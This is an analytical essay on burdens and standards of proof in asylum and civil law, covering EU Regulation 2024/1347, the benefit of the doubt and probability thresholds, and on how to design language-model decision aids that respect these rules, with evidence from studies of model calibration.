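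The British Act doesn't divide its two standards of proof exactly between past and future. The teacher's political opinion and his fear are both present facts about him, and his arrest is evidence of each. A designer who writes "past events: balance of probabilities; future risk: reasonable likelihood" has simplified the Act. An aid following that instruction might reject the teacher for failing to prove the nine days in custody, even though the official is satisfied from other evidence that he supports the party and is afraid.

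### The EU's conditions before and after June 2026

EU law turned the benefit of the doubt into conditions that bind officials. They now stand in Article 4(5) of Regulation 2024/1347, the European Parliament and Council's *Standards for the qualification of third-country nationals or stateless persons* (2024). When no document or other evidence supports part of an applicant's statements, the authority may not require more evidence on that part if four conditions are all met:

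- He has made a genuine effort to substantiate his application.
- He has submitted everything relevant that he has, and has given a satisfactory explanation for anything relevant that is missing.
- His account is coherent and plausible, and it does not contradict the relevant information available, whether specific or general.
- He has established his general credibility, taking into account, among other things, when he applied.

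When its conditions are met, Article 4(5) bars officials from demanding evidence for a statement, but it does not explicitly require them to believe the unsupported statement. The difference rarely matters in practice, because an official with a good reason for disbelief, such as a contradiction in the story, would normally also have a reason to find that one of the conditions fails. The official may then ask for more evidence, but a failed condition does not make the statement false.

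The Regulation began to apply on 12 June 2026, but some copies give 1 July, the date in the text as first published. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/1347* (2025) corrected it in September 2025. Refworld, a legal database, still lists 1 July for the European Parliament and Council's *Qualification Regulation* (2024) but gives 12 June as the date the old directive lapsed, which would leave nearly three weeks with neither in force. Euronews' *EU Migration Pact* (2026) reported on 12 June that the reforms were coming into effect, and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *New edition of the asylum handbook now available* (2026) also puts the full application of the wider package in June. A model trained on the uncorrected text could give the wrong date, so the sheet should include the correct one.

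The previous version was Article 4 of Directive 2011/95, in the chapter *Assessment of Applications for International Protection* (2011). The table lists the requirements side by side.

| Requirement | UNHCR Handbook | Directive 2011/95 | Regulation 2024/1347 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine effort by the applicant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Satisfactory explanation for missing evidence | Yes, among his general duties | Yes | Yes |
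| Coherent and plausible statements | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agreement with other information | Generally known facts | Specific and general information | Specific and general information |
| Prompt application | Not a condition | A separate condition, unless he shows good reason for delay | One factor in general credibility |
| General credibility | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The official's part | Obtain and check all available evidence first | Assess the claim in cooperation with the applicant | Assess the claim; the words "in cooperation with the applicant" are gone |

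The change to the timing condition helps applicants, at least on paper. Someone who applied late without good reason failed a condition outright under the Directive, but under the Regulation an official can note the delay and still find the applicant credible. The new article omits the words about good reason, though recital 27, in the preamble, tells officials to consider "where appropriate, the reasons for not having applied sooner". The phrase "benefit of the doubt" is also in that recital, so a designer who gives a model only the numbered articles will leave out both the phrase and the instruction to consider reasons for delay.

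The European Council on Refugees and Exiles (ECRE), a network of non-governmental organisations, had asked lawmakers to name the benefit of the doubt in the article itself, and regrets that it appears only in a recital (ECRE, 2025). It also wanted them to drop the demand for a "satisfactory explanation" and the reference to timing. ECRE fears that officials will continue to count missing papers and late applications against applicants' credibility, and recommends that states stop treating late submission of evidence as a sign that a claim is untrue.

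ECRE's objection to the timing test is well founded. UNHCR did not make prompt application a condition, and applicants delay for many reasons that have nothing to do with lying. ECRE cites *A, B and C* (2014), in which the Court of Justice held that authorities could not find an applicant not credible solely because he had not declared his sexuality at the outset. ECRE's case against the explanation requirement is weaker, because the Handbook also tells applicants to give "a satisfactory explanation for any lack of evidence". The recital matters more to someone writing a prompt than to a trained official, who will apply the four conditions whatever they are called.

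ECRE also identifies changes outside the conditions themselves. The new Article 4(1) no longer requires applicants to submit everything "as soon as possible", but a companion regulation on procedures imposes stricter duties, and under it the authority can treat a late applicant's claim as withdrawn. The duty to assess each claim individually has moved to that regulation. Applicants must still cooperate with the authority, but neither regulation now repeats the authority's duty to assess the claim in cooperation with them. ECRE argues that the case law of the European courts still requires the authority to do so.

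### When past persecution changes who must prove what

If the official accepts that police held and beat the teacher, that finding also counts as evidence of his future risk. UNHCR gives past persecution heavy weight but does not treat it as conclusive, particularly if conditions in the country have changed significantly. Long-standing US asylum regulations go further and presume that an applicant who proves past persecution on one of the Convention's grounds has a well-founded fear of future persecution. The government can rebut this presumption by proving, by a preponderance of the evidence, that circumstances have changed so fundamentally that the applicant no longer has a well-founded fear, or that he could avoid persecution by moving elsewhere in his country and could reasonably be expected to do so.

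This is a presumption of Morgan's kind, because it moves the burden of persuasion to the government. Unlike the Californian presumption about the returned IOU, it does not end when a government lawyer files one credible report about a new president. The government has to persuade the judge that the change is real and large enough.

In the EU, Article 4(4) makes past persecution "a serious indication" of a well-founded fear, unless there are good reasons to think it won't be repeated. It doesn't specify who must supply those reasons. The Lund law professor Gregor Noll (2006), in *Evidentiary Assessment in Refugee Status Determination and the EU Qualification Directive*, studied nearly identical wording in the 2004 version and concluded that the state must supply them. He argued that the provision would add nothing to the ordinary rules if the applicant and the state shared this task. He also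 thought that general references to improved conditions were not enough, and that the state must show why the particular applicant would be safe.

Noll's reading is sensible, but the 2024 Regulation gives opponents a new argument. Article 8, which covers whether an applicant could live safely in another part of their own country, expressly places the burden of showing this on the authority. Opponents can argue that lawmakers would have said the same in Article 4(4) if they had meant it. Until a court decides, a sheet should mark the entry as disputed instead of letting the model choose a reading.

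Article 8 also requires the authority to presume that the teacher has no effective protection if his persecutors are the state or its agents. In that case, the authority need not look for a safe region, and may do so only if it is clearly established that the persecutor's power is limited to some area or that the state controls only parts of the country. If a private militia had beaten him, the authority would have to examine whether a safe region existed and would bear the burden of proving that it did.

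### A separate rule or part of the standard of proof?

Specialists disagree about whether the benefit of the doubt is a separate rule or part of the standard of proof, and UNHCR's documents support both views. The Handbook gives it its own heading and conditions, and places it at the end of the inquiry. Paragraph 12 of the Note describes it as part of the standard of proof for the applicant's statements. An official doesn't have to be fully convinced of every fact, so some doubt will normally remain, and it should not count against a story that is coherent and plausible on the whole.

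If the standard requires only a coherent and plausible story, an applicant who tells one has met it, and a separate benefit-of-the-doubt rule adds nothing. With a separate rule, an official might also count the same difficulty twice, by lowering the standard because refugees can't bring documents and then excusing the remaining doubt for the same reason.

Noll supports the other view. He calls Article 4(5) an "alleviating evidentiary rule", one that eases the applicant's task. He also found that the directive set no standard of proof for asylum claims, so it is hard to see how the rule could merely restate one. Some of the conditions also have little to do with probability. If the teacher wrote to his brother asking for papers, that shows he made an effort, but it's only weak evidence that police beat him.

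The disagreement matters most when a legislature raises the standard of proof. Suppose a country requires past events to be proved on the balance of probabilities, and the official thinks it equally likely that the arrest did or didn't happen, even though the teacher has met every published condition. The official should accept the arrest if the benefit of the doubt is a separate rule, but not if it is only a name for the low standard that the legislature replaced.

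Noll's view fits the EU text better, since Article 4(5) applies to individual statements and depends partly on the applicant's conduct. UNHCR's 1998 account fits a system that already applies a generous standard to past events. A designer can accommodate both views by having the aid record its finding on each condition separately from its assessment of how convincing the story is. The findings can't be recovered from a single credibility score, and a separate record of them would still be usable if a court later decided that the conditions are only guidance on the standard.

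### The teacher's file from start to finish

The sheet for the teacher's claim under the EU Regulation needs two columns.

| Field | What happened | What would happen on return |
|---|---|---|
| Fact in issue | Whether police held and beat him over the leaflets | Whether he has a well-founded fear of persecution for his politics |
| Burden of production | He submits what he has; the authority helps establish the facts | He explains his fear; the authority obtains current country information |
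| Burden of persuasion | The teacher, eased by the benefit of the doubt | The teacher; on Noll's reading, the authority must show why past persecution would not recur |
| Standard of proof | None stated in the Regulation; enter the national rule | Reasonable likelihood |
| What helps him | Meeting all four conditions of Article 4(5) | Past persecution, as a serious indication of his fear |
| What defeats that help | Failure of any condition | Good reasons to think it will not be repeated |
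| What happens next | Accept the statement, or ask for more evidence if a condition fails | Recognise him as a refugee if he meets the rest of the definition |

The official first divides the story into separate factual claims: the teacher supported the party, police arrested him with leaflets, they held him for nine days, and they beat him. The country report makes all of this plausible but doesn't mention him. General evidence like this was not enough for the sugar company in the Fijian loan case, because Judge Kermode wanted proof about one particular grower. In the asylum claim, general evidence only has to show that the teacher's account doesn't contradict what is known, and his own statements supply the evidence about him in particular.

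The official then asks about the missing papers. The teacher replies that he never formally joined the party and that the police kept his identity card. He has written to his brother for the slip the police issued on his release, and he hands over the reply, in which his brother writes that he is too frightened to send it. Unless something contradicts this, the teacher has made a genuine effort and explained why the papers are missing.

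At a further interview, the official asks the teacher about the two dates. He remembers that the arrest was on a market day and says he guessed the date on the form. After ten months of travel, an error of a week is minor, and nothing in the claim depends on it. If the country report had put the first arrests on 8 March, the date would matter, since an arrest on 3 March would run counter to the available information. The official would then need to find out whether the report or the form was wrong. So an aid can't label a discrepancy minor from its size alone.

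The rest of the teacher's account stayed the same between the form and the interview, and he applied within a week. All four conditions hold, so the official accepts that he was detained and beaten. Assuming the detention and beating were severe enough to count as persecution, the official treats them as a serious indication that his fear is well founded. The arrests continue, and nothing suggests that the police have lost interest in him. The official presumes that he has no effective protection elsewhere in the country, because the police are agents of the state, and grants him refugee status.

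A small change to the file can separate the EU from Britain. Suppose that the teacher meets all four conditions but that the official, after the second interview, still can't tell whether he really supported the party or just invented the leaflets, and has no reason to think the police believed he supported it. On the separate-rule reading of Article 4(5), the official accepts his statement and moves on to the risk. Under section 32 the official has to decide on the balance of probabilities whether he holds the opinion. The evidence is a tie, so he fails, and the official refuses refugee status without reaching the risk. (He could still argue that removal would breach his human rights, which is a different claim with a different test.)

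Suppose instead that everyone accepts that police beat the teacher for his politics, but a new government has since promised to legalise the party, and the evidence is evenly balanced on whether the danger has passed. Under the American presumption, the judge must find for him on future risk, because the government has not proved a fundamental change, unless it can prove that he could safely and reasonably live elsewhere in the country. He gets the same result in the EU if Noll is right about Article 4(4). If Noll is wrong, the official weighs the beating with all the other evidence and asks whether persecution is reasonably likely. That test is low, so the teacher may well still win, but he would win on the official's estimate of the risk and not because the authority had failed to prove its case.

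## When a probability threshold can replace the rule

An official who estimates the teacher's risk could give the estimate as a number, and so can a language model. This suggests a much simpler decision aid than one built on specification sheets. The model reads the file and estimates the probability, p, that the disputed fact is true, and ordinary code compares p with a fixed threshold. If the design works, the threshold can replace both the burden of persuasion and the standard of proof.

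### From the costs of error to a threshold

Let C1 be the cost of wrongly finding for the side that bears the burden, and C2 the cost of wrongly finding against it. The fact is false with probability 1 − p, so finding for that side has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1. Finding against it has an expected cost of p × C2. A court that wants to keep the expected cost down should find for the side with the burden when (1 − p) × C1 is smaller than p × C2, which rearranges to:

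p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold for convicting is 10/11, or about 0.91. When the probability of guilt is 0.85, convicting has an expected harm of 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 and acquitting has an expected harm of only 0.85, so the court should acquit even though the defendant is probably guilty.

If refusing protection to someone in danger is nine times as bad as granting it to someone who is safe, the threshold is 1/10. An applicant with a 20% risk wins, because the expected harm is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 from refusing him and 0.8 from protecting him. The Law Lords gave much the same reason for accepting a test below one half in asylum cases. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, which is the usual numerical reading of the balance of probabilities. If p is exactly 0.5, the side with the burden loses, because p has to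 exceed the threshold.

Treating a false conviction as ten times as bad as a false acquittal doesn't mean that courts will free ten guilty people for every innocent one they convict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) points out that the ratio of errors depends on which cases come to court. If 1,000 defendants each have a 0.95 probability of guilt, the court convicts them all, and can expect to convict 50 innocent people and free no guilty ones. If each has a probability of 0.85, it acquits them all and frees about 850 guilty people.

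C1 and C2 are hard to determine. A wrongful conviction for murder is worse than one for petty theft, so the formula seems to give different thresholds, though the law states one standard for both. *On Rational Jurisprudence* (Dale, 2022) quotes the American judge Richard Posner as reporting that judges who put a number on "beyond reasonable doubt" generally pick one between 0.75 and 0.95. By the formula, a judge who picks 0.75 thinks a wrongful conviction three times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and one who picks 0.95 thinks it nineteen times as bad.

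American courts have resisted putting a number on reasonable doubt. In *McCullough v. State* (1983), a trial judge had placed it at about seven and a half on a scale of ten. The Supreme Court of Nevada held that this was an error because the concept is qualitative and a number may lower the prosecution's burden. The court had reason to worry, since a threshold of 0.75 implies that a wrongful conviction is only three times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. In *U.S. v. Glass* (1988), a federal appeals court thought that even verbal definitions only "muddy the water". A designer who writes 0.91 into a program is making a choice that these courts declined to make, and the specification should record who made it and why.

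### High probabilities from statistics alone

In an example from the law professor Laurence Tribe, a bus runs down Mrs Brown, who is colour-blind. Nobody else saw the accident. The Blue Bus company owns 80% of the buses in town and Red Bus owns the rest. The probability that a blue bus hit her is 0.8, well above 0.5, yet most people think she should not win against Blue Bus on that figure alone. If that figure were enough, Blue Bus would have to pay for every unwitnessed bus accident in town, including those Red Bus caused.

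The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and no witness can say who paid. Each spectator is 50.1% likely to have got in free, so the organisers could apparently sue all of them and win, including the 499 who paid. A higher threshold doesn't solve the problem. In another example, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack and kill a guard, and nobody knows which one stood aside. Each prisoner's probability of guilt is 0.99, which is above even the criminal threshold of 0.91.

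The blue bus example is based on a real case, *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), in which the defendant's timetable was consistent with one of its buses having been at the scene. The highest court in Massachusetts ruled that liability could not rest on the "mathematical chances" alone, as *The Case for Sensitivity* recounts.

The psychologist Gary Wells tested people's reactions to such evidence in experiments published in 1992. His mock jurors read about a woman who saw a bus kill her dog but couldn't identify the bus. Some learned that the Blue Bus company ran 80% of the traffic on that road. Others learned that an attendant had recorded a blue bus there at the time, and that a second witness said the attendant's records were wrong 20% of the time. Both groups put the probability that a blue bus was responsible at about 80% on average, but only 8.2% of the first group found the company liable,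 compared with 67.1% of the second.

Wells got a similar split with tyre tracks. Participants tended not to find the company liable when an official testified that the tracks matched 80% of Blue Bus's vehicles and 20% of its competitor's. They tended to find it liable when he said he believed a blue bus had killed the dog, based on a technique that was right 80% of the time. Wells suggested that people disregard evidence that would be equally true whoever was responsible. Blue Bus's share of the traffic is the same whichever bus killed the dog, but the official's belief is right only if a blue bus did.

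Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999) offered another explanation in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence*. They proposed that people don't hold Blue Bus liable when they can easily picture the other company's bus hitting the dog. In one version, the official admitted under cross-examination that the other company's bus could have done it. Participants who could more easily imagine this were less likely to hold Blue Bus liable, though their probability estimates were the same. Under either explanation, a decision aid that compares p with 0.5 will disagree with most of Wells's participants about the traffic statistics.

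The participants may have been wrong. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) argues that statistics should be enough on their own, even for a criminal conviction. Eyewitnesses make many mistakes too, and a court that ignores good statistics will probably make more errors overall. Some American appeals courts have upheld convictions that rest almost entirely on a DNA match from a database search, where the evidence is largely a statistic about how rare the profile is.

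Language models make the problem more pressing because their general knowledge can affect p without anyone offering it as evidence. If people repay 95% of loans from friends, a model could start with p at 0.95, and the borrower, who has the burden of proof, would pass a threshold of 0.5 without saying anything.

### What should go into the probability

One response is to look only at how far the evidence favours one side. Bayes' theorem, in its odds form, separates this from the starting point:

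odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before it

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The American scholar Edward Cheng and others argue that the ratio for bare statistics is one. Blue Bus would own 80% of the buses whichever bus hit Mrs Brown, so if the court starts at even odds it stays there, and she loses because a tie goes against her. By contrast, if the attendant is right 80% of the time about either company, he is four times as likely to record a blue bus when the bus was blue as when it wasn't, and even odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. The ratio therefore separates Wells's two versions. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports objections, including an argument that under plausible assumptions the ratio for bare statistics is well above one.

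Starting at even odds can also mislead. In *State v. Spann*, a case Dale discusses, an expert assumed a 50% chance that the defendant was a child's father and concluded from blood tests that the chance was 96.55%. The defence pointed out that she would have given the same figure if he had been abroad when the child was conceived. Her result corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 28, so from a starting probability of 1% the same tests would have given about 22%. In *State v. Skipper*, the Supreme Court of Connecticut worried instead that the presumption of innocence might require a starting probability of zero, from which no evidence could lead to a conviction. Dale rejects this because a juror can refuse to convict without evidence and still admit that the defendant might be guilty.

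Dale also proved that a threshold by itself hardly constrains a juror's verdicts. If a juror acquits when there is no evidence and would convict on at least one possible set of evidence, their verdicts will always match those of someone who starts at even odds and applies a fixed threshold, provided we can choose how much each piece of testimony moves that person's probability. This is true even of a juror who convicts as soon as two witnesses have spoken, whatever they said. So a vendor who promises that a decision aid "applies a 0.91 threshold" has disclosed very little, and testers also need to see what moves the probability.

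Group membership should perhaps not change the probability of guilt much. *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence* (Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi, 2026) discusses *United States v. Vue*, in which two Hmong brothers faced drug charges in Minneapolis. According to the data available to police, 95% of the area's smuggling cases involved Hmong people, who made up 6% of the population. That seems to give a likelihood ratio of about 15. If the other evidence had put the probability of guilt at 50%, adding the brothers' ancestry would raise it to about 94%.

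Di Bello and colleagues reply that this ratio concerns having committed some drug offence at some time. The court needs the probability that the perpetrator of this particular offence is Hmong, which may be quite different because crimes vary in place, method and other ways. They conclude that this probability is unknown, so nobody can say how strongly the profile supports guilt. They compare the profile to an eyewitness identification made in unknown light and at an unknown distance, and think we should admit that we can't assess such evidence. A probabilist could answer that averages are meant for this kind of ignorance. Di Bello and colleagues set aside the rodeo and prison yard cases because attending a rodeo has no meaningful link to gatecrashing, whereas people think of a criminal record as linked to crime.

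Designers should therefore have the model list what it relied on, and should exclude from p anything that would be equally true of thousands of other people, unless the applicable law allows it.

### Two claims at 0.7

Most cases depend on more than one fact. Suppose a customer gets a refund if she proves that her washing machine was faulty on delivery and that she reported the fault within a month. The model assigns each fact a probability of 0.7, and the two facts are independent. She wins if the program applies a threshold of 0.5 to each fact separately, but loses if it applies the threshold to the claim as a whole, because the probability that both facts are true is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

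Checking the facts separately also has a drawback. A claimant who needs three independent facts and proves each to 0.6 wins, though the chance that all three are true is only about 22%. Still, common-law courts seem to work this way, and Lord Hoffmann's rule that a proved fact has the value 1 helps to explain how. Once the court finds that the machine was faulty, the remaining 30% doubt doesn't carry over to the question of the report. A decision aid that multiplies probabilities therefore applies a different rule from the court's, even if its arithmetic is better.

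English judges have disagreed about using probability in fact-finding. The Court of Appeal criticised a lower court's use of it in *Re A* (2018). Hunt and Mostyn (2019) defended that use, arguing that the laws of probability keep fact-finding free of contradictions, though they did not claim that judges have to calculate probabilities.

Cheng would have the court compare the customer's case with each specific alternative.

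| What happened | Probability |
|---|---|
| Faulty, and reported in time | 0.49 |
| Faulty, but reported late | 0.21 |
| Not faulty, but reported in time | 0.21 |
| Not faulty, and reported late | 0.09 |

Her account is by far the most likely of the four, so she wins. The philosopher Rafal Urbaniak objects that this result depends on splitting the defence into separate accounts. The shop doesn't have to say which fact is false, and the probability that at least one of them is false is 0.51.

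In *On the Significance of Batting Averages and Strikeout Totals*, Ronald Allen blames the usual picture of a civil trial, in which the court compares the plaintiff's case with its negation. He and Michael Pardo later developed an alternative called relative plausibility. On their view, a court compares the parties' explanations and asks which accounts better for the evidence, given how coherent, simple and complete each is. A higher standard of proof requires a wider gap between the explanations. The court doesn't need numerical probabilities, which Allen and Pardo think decision-makers would mostly have to make up.

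This can give a different result from a threshold. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.4 to the customer's account, 0.2 to the shop's, and 0.4 to explanations that neither side has offered. Her account is twice as probable as the shop's, but it falls below a threshold of 0.5.

Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, thinks the two camps are describing the same thing at different levels. We can describe a program by its task, such as sorting numbers, or by the method it uses, and an objection to the method is not an argument against the description of the task. Similarly, he argues, Allen and Pardo describe what courts do (compare explanations), and probability theory provides a way to do it. If the comparisons meet some basic consistency requirements, such as not depending on the order in which the court considers the evidence, then relative plausibility amounts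 to the odds between the two explanations.

Lazic's point about levels is a good one, but it doesn't settle which explanations to compare. He resolves the 0.7 problem by multiplying odds: (0.7/0.3) × (0.7/0.3) is about 5.4 in the plaintiff's favour. That figure compares both facts being true with both being false, 0.49 against 0.09. Against "at least one is false", the odds are 0.49 to 0.51 and she is slightly behind. (He also argues, more simply, that the law requires each claim to meet the standard individually, so there is no reason to work out the joint probability.)

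He invites sceptics to write a program that reasons by relative plausibility. A language model that compares two accounts of a file is arguably already such a program, though nobody can directly see how it weighs simplicity against coherence.

### The balance of the evidence and its amount

A probability describes which way the evidence leans, but not how much evidence there is. For example, one veteran with a back injury may have a thick file in which equally good doctors disagree about the cause, while another has a file with no evidence about the cause. A model might reasonably give both a probability of 0.5. No threshold could then separate them, though only the first veteran should get the benefit of the doubt.

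The American scholar Dale Nance argues that a court should ask how probable the claim is and also whether the court has the evidence that a conscientious investigation would have produced. This would explain why Kermode complained that the sugar company hadn't called the other grower named Jasodra. It may also explain the blue bus case, if Mrs Brown could have looked for repair records or asked other passengers. It doesn't help with the rodeo case, because there is no more evidence to find and this isn't the organisers' fault.

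Lazic suggests accounting for missing evidence by raising the likelihood ratio to a power between 0 and 1. If the evidence favours guilt by 9 to 1 but nobody has found the victim's body, a power of one half reduces the ratio from 9 to 3. If the odds were even beforehand, the probability of guilt drops from 0.9 to 0.75. He admits that choosing the power may be difficult.

Another difficulty is that the adjustment always pulls the ratio towards one. If the starting odds are even, this moves the probability towards 0.5. That protects an accused person but has the wrong effect under the veterans' rule. When a thin file leans against the veteran, the adjustment would move the probability closer to a balance, and she could win because the evidence was poor. A decision aid should instead report how complete the file is as a separate finding and let the applicable rule determine what follows.

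### What a miscalibrated probability does

Even a well-chosen threshold works only if the model is calibrated. This means, for example, that the fact is true in about 80% of the cases to which the model gives a probability of 0.8.

If a model assigns a 0.95 probability of guilt in each of 100 criminal cases but only 80 of the defendants are guilty, a program with a threshold of 0.91 convicts all 100, including 20 innocent people. Counting each wrongful conviction as 10 units of harm and each wrongful acquittal as 1, convicting everyone does 200 units of harm, while acquitting everyone would have done 80. In a civil case with a threshold of 0.5, the same overconfidence would do no harm, because 0.95 and 0.80 are both above the threshold.

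The asylum threshold is vulnerable to errors at the low end of the scale. If a model reports a risk of 0.05 for each of 100 applicants and the true figure is 0.20, the program refuses them all. Twenty of them are in danger, and at a loss of 9 each the total is 180. Protecting everyone would have produced a loss of 80. A designer therefore needs evidence that the model is well calibrated near the threshold, not just on average across the scale.

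The best available figures on legal files come from Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*. Saka, who works at the legal-AI company JudicialMind, gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 the facts of 200 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked for the probability that the court had found a violation. The court had found one in exactly half of the cases. On average, the stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 16 percentage points for Claude and 21 for GPT-5.5. Errors of that size could easily put a case on the wrong side of a threshold of 0.91 or 0.10.

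Saka also had the models score each paragraph of the facts and combined the scores with Bayes' theorem and another formal method. The average error rose to about 46 points. In one case, the court had found that national judges violated a father's rights by rejecting his paternity claim as too late. Claude's overall estimate was 0.70, and all nine of its paragraph scores were above 0.50. But the formula started from a probability of 0.90, the share of training cases that ended in a violation, so it counted any paragraph scored below 0.90 as evidence against a violation. The combined probability of a violation was 0.12, while averaging the nine scores gave 0.79.

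These tests measured how well models predict a court's ruling from facts stated in its finished judgments, which are tidier than real case files. A ruling also doesn't show whether a disputed event happened, so a model could be perfectly calibrated on rulings and still be unreliable about whether the borrower handed over the cash.

Other recent evidence suggests overconfidence. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested chatbots on legal cases and found that their average confidence stayed between 8.8 and 9.4 out of 10, even as accuracy fell on cases about newer statutes. The rate of high-confidence errors was 6.7% for ChatGPT, 15.0% for Perplexity and 31.7% for Meta AI. These figures aren't a formal measure of calibration, and the errors were about legal conclusions, not disputed facts.

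*Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) tests models on a narrower task, spotting where French judgments rely on a legal provision without citing it. Every model was worse calibrated on passages where expert annotators disagreed. If this carries over to disputed facts, models will be least reliable in close cases, where burdens of proof matter most.

Wording can shift the probability too. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models everyday statements with one new piece of information, introduced with either "you learned" or "someone said". In 13 of 15 set-ups, "someone said" reduced the average movement in the right direction by 2 to 9 percentage points. Some discount for hearsay is sensible, and the data don't show how large it should be. But in several set-ups "someone said" also made models more likely to move in the wrong direction, which is worrying because a case file consists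 largely of what people said.

Models that give a single probability estimate also tend to give values near 0 or 1. If nearly every answer is 0.02 or 0.98, raising the threshold from a civil standard of 0.5 to a criminal standard of 0.91 changes almost no results. Jhang reduced this clustering in all 15 set-ups by asking for five weighted estimates.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models can apply a threshold themselves. The models gained one point for a correct answer to a general-knowledge or science question, lost a stated number of points for a wrong one, and scored zero if they declined to answer. With a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least 10/11, or about 0.91, the same threshold as in the criminal example. The models answered almost every question, however high the penalty.

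Scores improved when Wang and colleagues applied the threshold afterwards, in code, to the confidence the models had stated. On the hardest questions, with penalties of 10 or more, Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from −0.52 to −0.17 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. That supports using ordinary code to compare confidence with the threshold. But all ten models listed still scored below zero, which is worse than never answering, because their stated confidence was too high.

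Designers can recalibrate a model by adjusting its stated probabilities to match the frequencies in past cases, but this doesn't make the model any better at telling true claims from false ones. Pollanen (2026) examines this limit in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* for tools that predict violent offences by people awaiting trial. If 3% of defendants will commit such an offence, a "high risk" label needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 to be right half the time, and existing tools have ratios between 2 and 6. With a ratio of 4, about 11% of the people labelled high risk would go on to offend. A calibrated tool would therefore give them a probability of 0.11, and raising it to 0.5 would make the tool miscalibrated.

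### When a threshold is enough

A threshold works best when the legal question is how likely something is. The danger the teacher would face on return is a good example, and general information about how police treat party members is proper evidence of that danger. Di Bello and colleagues note that people also object less to profile evidence in bail decisions, which concern the risk of any future offence. The designer still has to show that the model can distinguish a 5% risk from a 20% risk.

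A threshold can also handle an ordinary civil dispute over one fact if both sides have given evidence about the event itself. For example, if a neighbour testifies that he saw the borrower arrive with an envelope, a program can find for the borrower when the probability of repayment is above 0.5 and for the lender otherwise. That probability must reflect the testimony, not the general habits of borrowers.

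A probability threshold isn't enough for the returned IOU, because an unanswered presumption decides the point even if the model assigns only a 20% chance that the borrower paid. It isn't enough for the teacher's account of his arrest either, because one of the conditions is a genuine effort to support his claim, which isn't a probability. For an accused person, a 0.99 probability of guilt shouldn't be enough if it comes only from having been in the yard.

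Some of these cases need only a few checks before the program compares a probability with the threshold. It can check whether there is evidence about this particular event, whether the file is reasonably complete, and whether a presumption remains unanswered. If a claim depends on several facts, it can run the checks for each one. But the designer then has to specify what follows from each result, and the threshold covers only the standard of proof.

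## Separating findings of fact from the burden rule

To apply the burden of persuasion as well, a designer can split the work between the model and a short program. The model reads the file and classifies each disputed fact as proved, disproved or unproven to the required standard. The program then applies the burden rule from the specification sheet to these findings. For the loan, the outcome is judgment for the borrower if repayment is proved, and for the lender if it is disproved or unproven. To put the burden on the lender instead, the designer changes one entry in the program so that "unproven" leads to judgment for the borrower.

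Designers have to give the model the standard of proof, since the neighbour's testimony about the envelope may prove repayment in the civil claim but not in a prosecution. They should probably withhold who carries the burden, which the model doesn't need. If the prompt says that the lender wins on "unproven", the model might pick its finding to fit the result that looked right from the start.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?*, write a similar design as a formula:

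decision = A(c₁, …, cₙ)

Each condition is satisfied, not satisfied or unknown, and A is a fixed function that combines these values into a decision. Suppose a benefit requires both residence and employment. If the applicant has no job, A returns "no", whatever the evidence on residence. If she has a job but her residence is unknown, A returns "insufficient evidence", which would leave a court unable to decide. A burden rule prevents this result. Before A runs, the program replaces each "unknown" with the value that is unfavorable to the party who has to prove that condition. If the applicant has to prove residence, the program enters "not satisfied" and refuses the benefit.

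### Can a model report "unproven"?

The design is useless if the model hardly ever reports that a fact is unproven. Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Know Your Limits*, using clauses from real non-disclosure agreements. Five models had to decide whether a clause guaranteed that a statement about the agreement was true, ruled it out, or did neither ("neutral"). One clause let a company use confidential information solely for the purpose for which the other side had disclosed it. The statement was that the company could use the information only for purposes stated in the agreement. The right answer is "neutral", because the agreement may never have stated the purpose, though many lawyers would accept the statement.

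When the models answered directly, they were right 56% to 68% of the time. Their most common mistake, in 12% to 30% of all examples, was to treat a neutral statement as guaranteed. The reverse mistake happened in 1% to 10%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models fill gaps in the text with their own assumptions.

They also had the models translate each clause into formal logic and passed the result to a solver, a program that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together. For all five models, the errors now leaned the other way, because an assumption that nobody has written down does not exist for a solver. With DeepSeek-V3.2's translations, for example, the solver marked guaranteed statements as neutral in 21.5% of the examples and made the opposite mistake in 1.1%. (Models don't always lean towards "guaranteed", though. DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B leaned heavily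 towards "neutral" when they reasoned over the formulas themselves.)

Strict logical proof is a higher standard than any court applies. The neighbour's testimony can never guarantee that the borrower repaid, so a solver would label repayment neutral in a case that the borrower should win. The study is good evidence of which way models err, but weaker evidence of how often they would misjudge the balance of probabilities. The two human annotators agreed on only 81% of the labels, mostly disagreeing about whether a statement was guaranteed or neutral. The models tested are also some way behind the best models of late 2026.

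One proposal in the paper would suit a decision aid well. When the solver returns "neutral", the system would find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change the answer and show them to a lawyer. In the Fijian loan case, the system might report that the company's payroll evidence proves payment only if one assumes that the person who collected the envelope was the right Jasodra, an assumption Judge Kermode declined to make.

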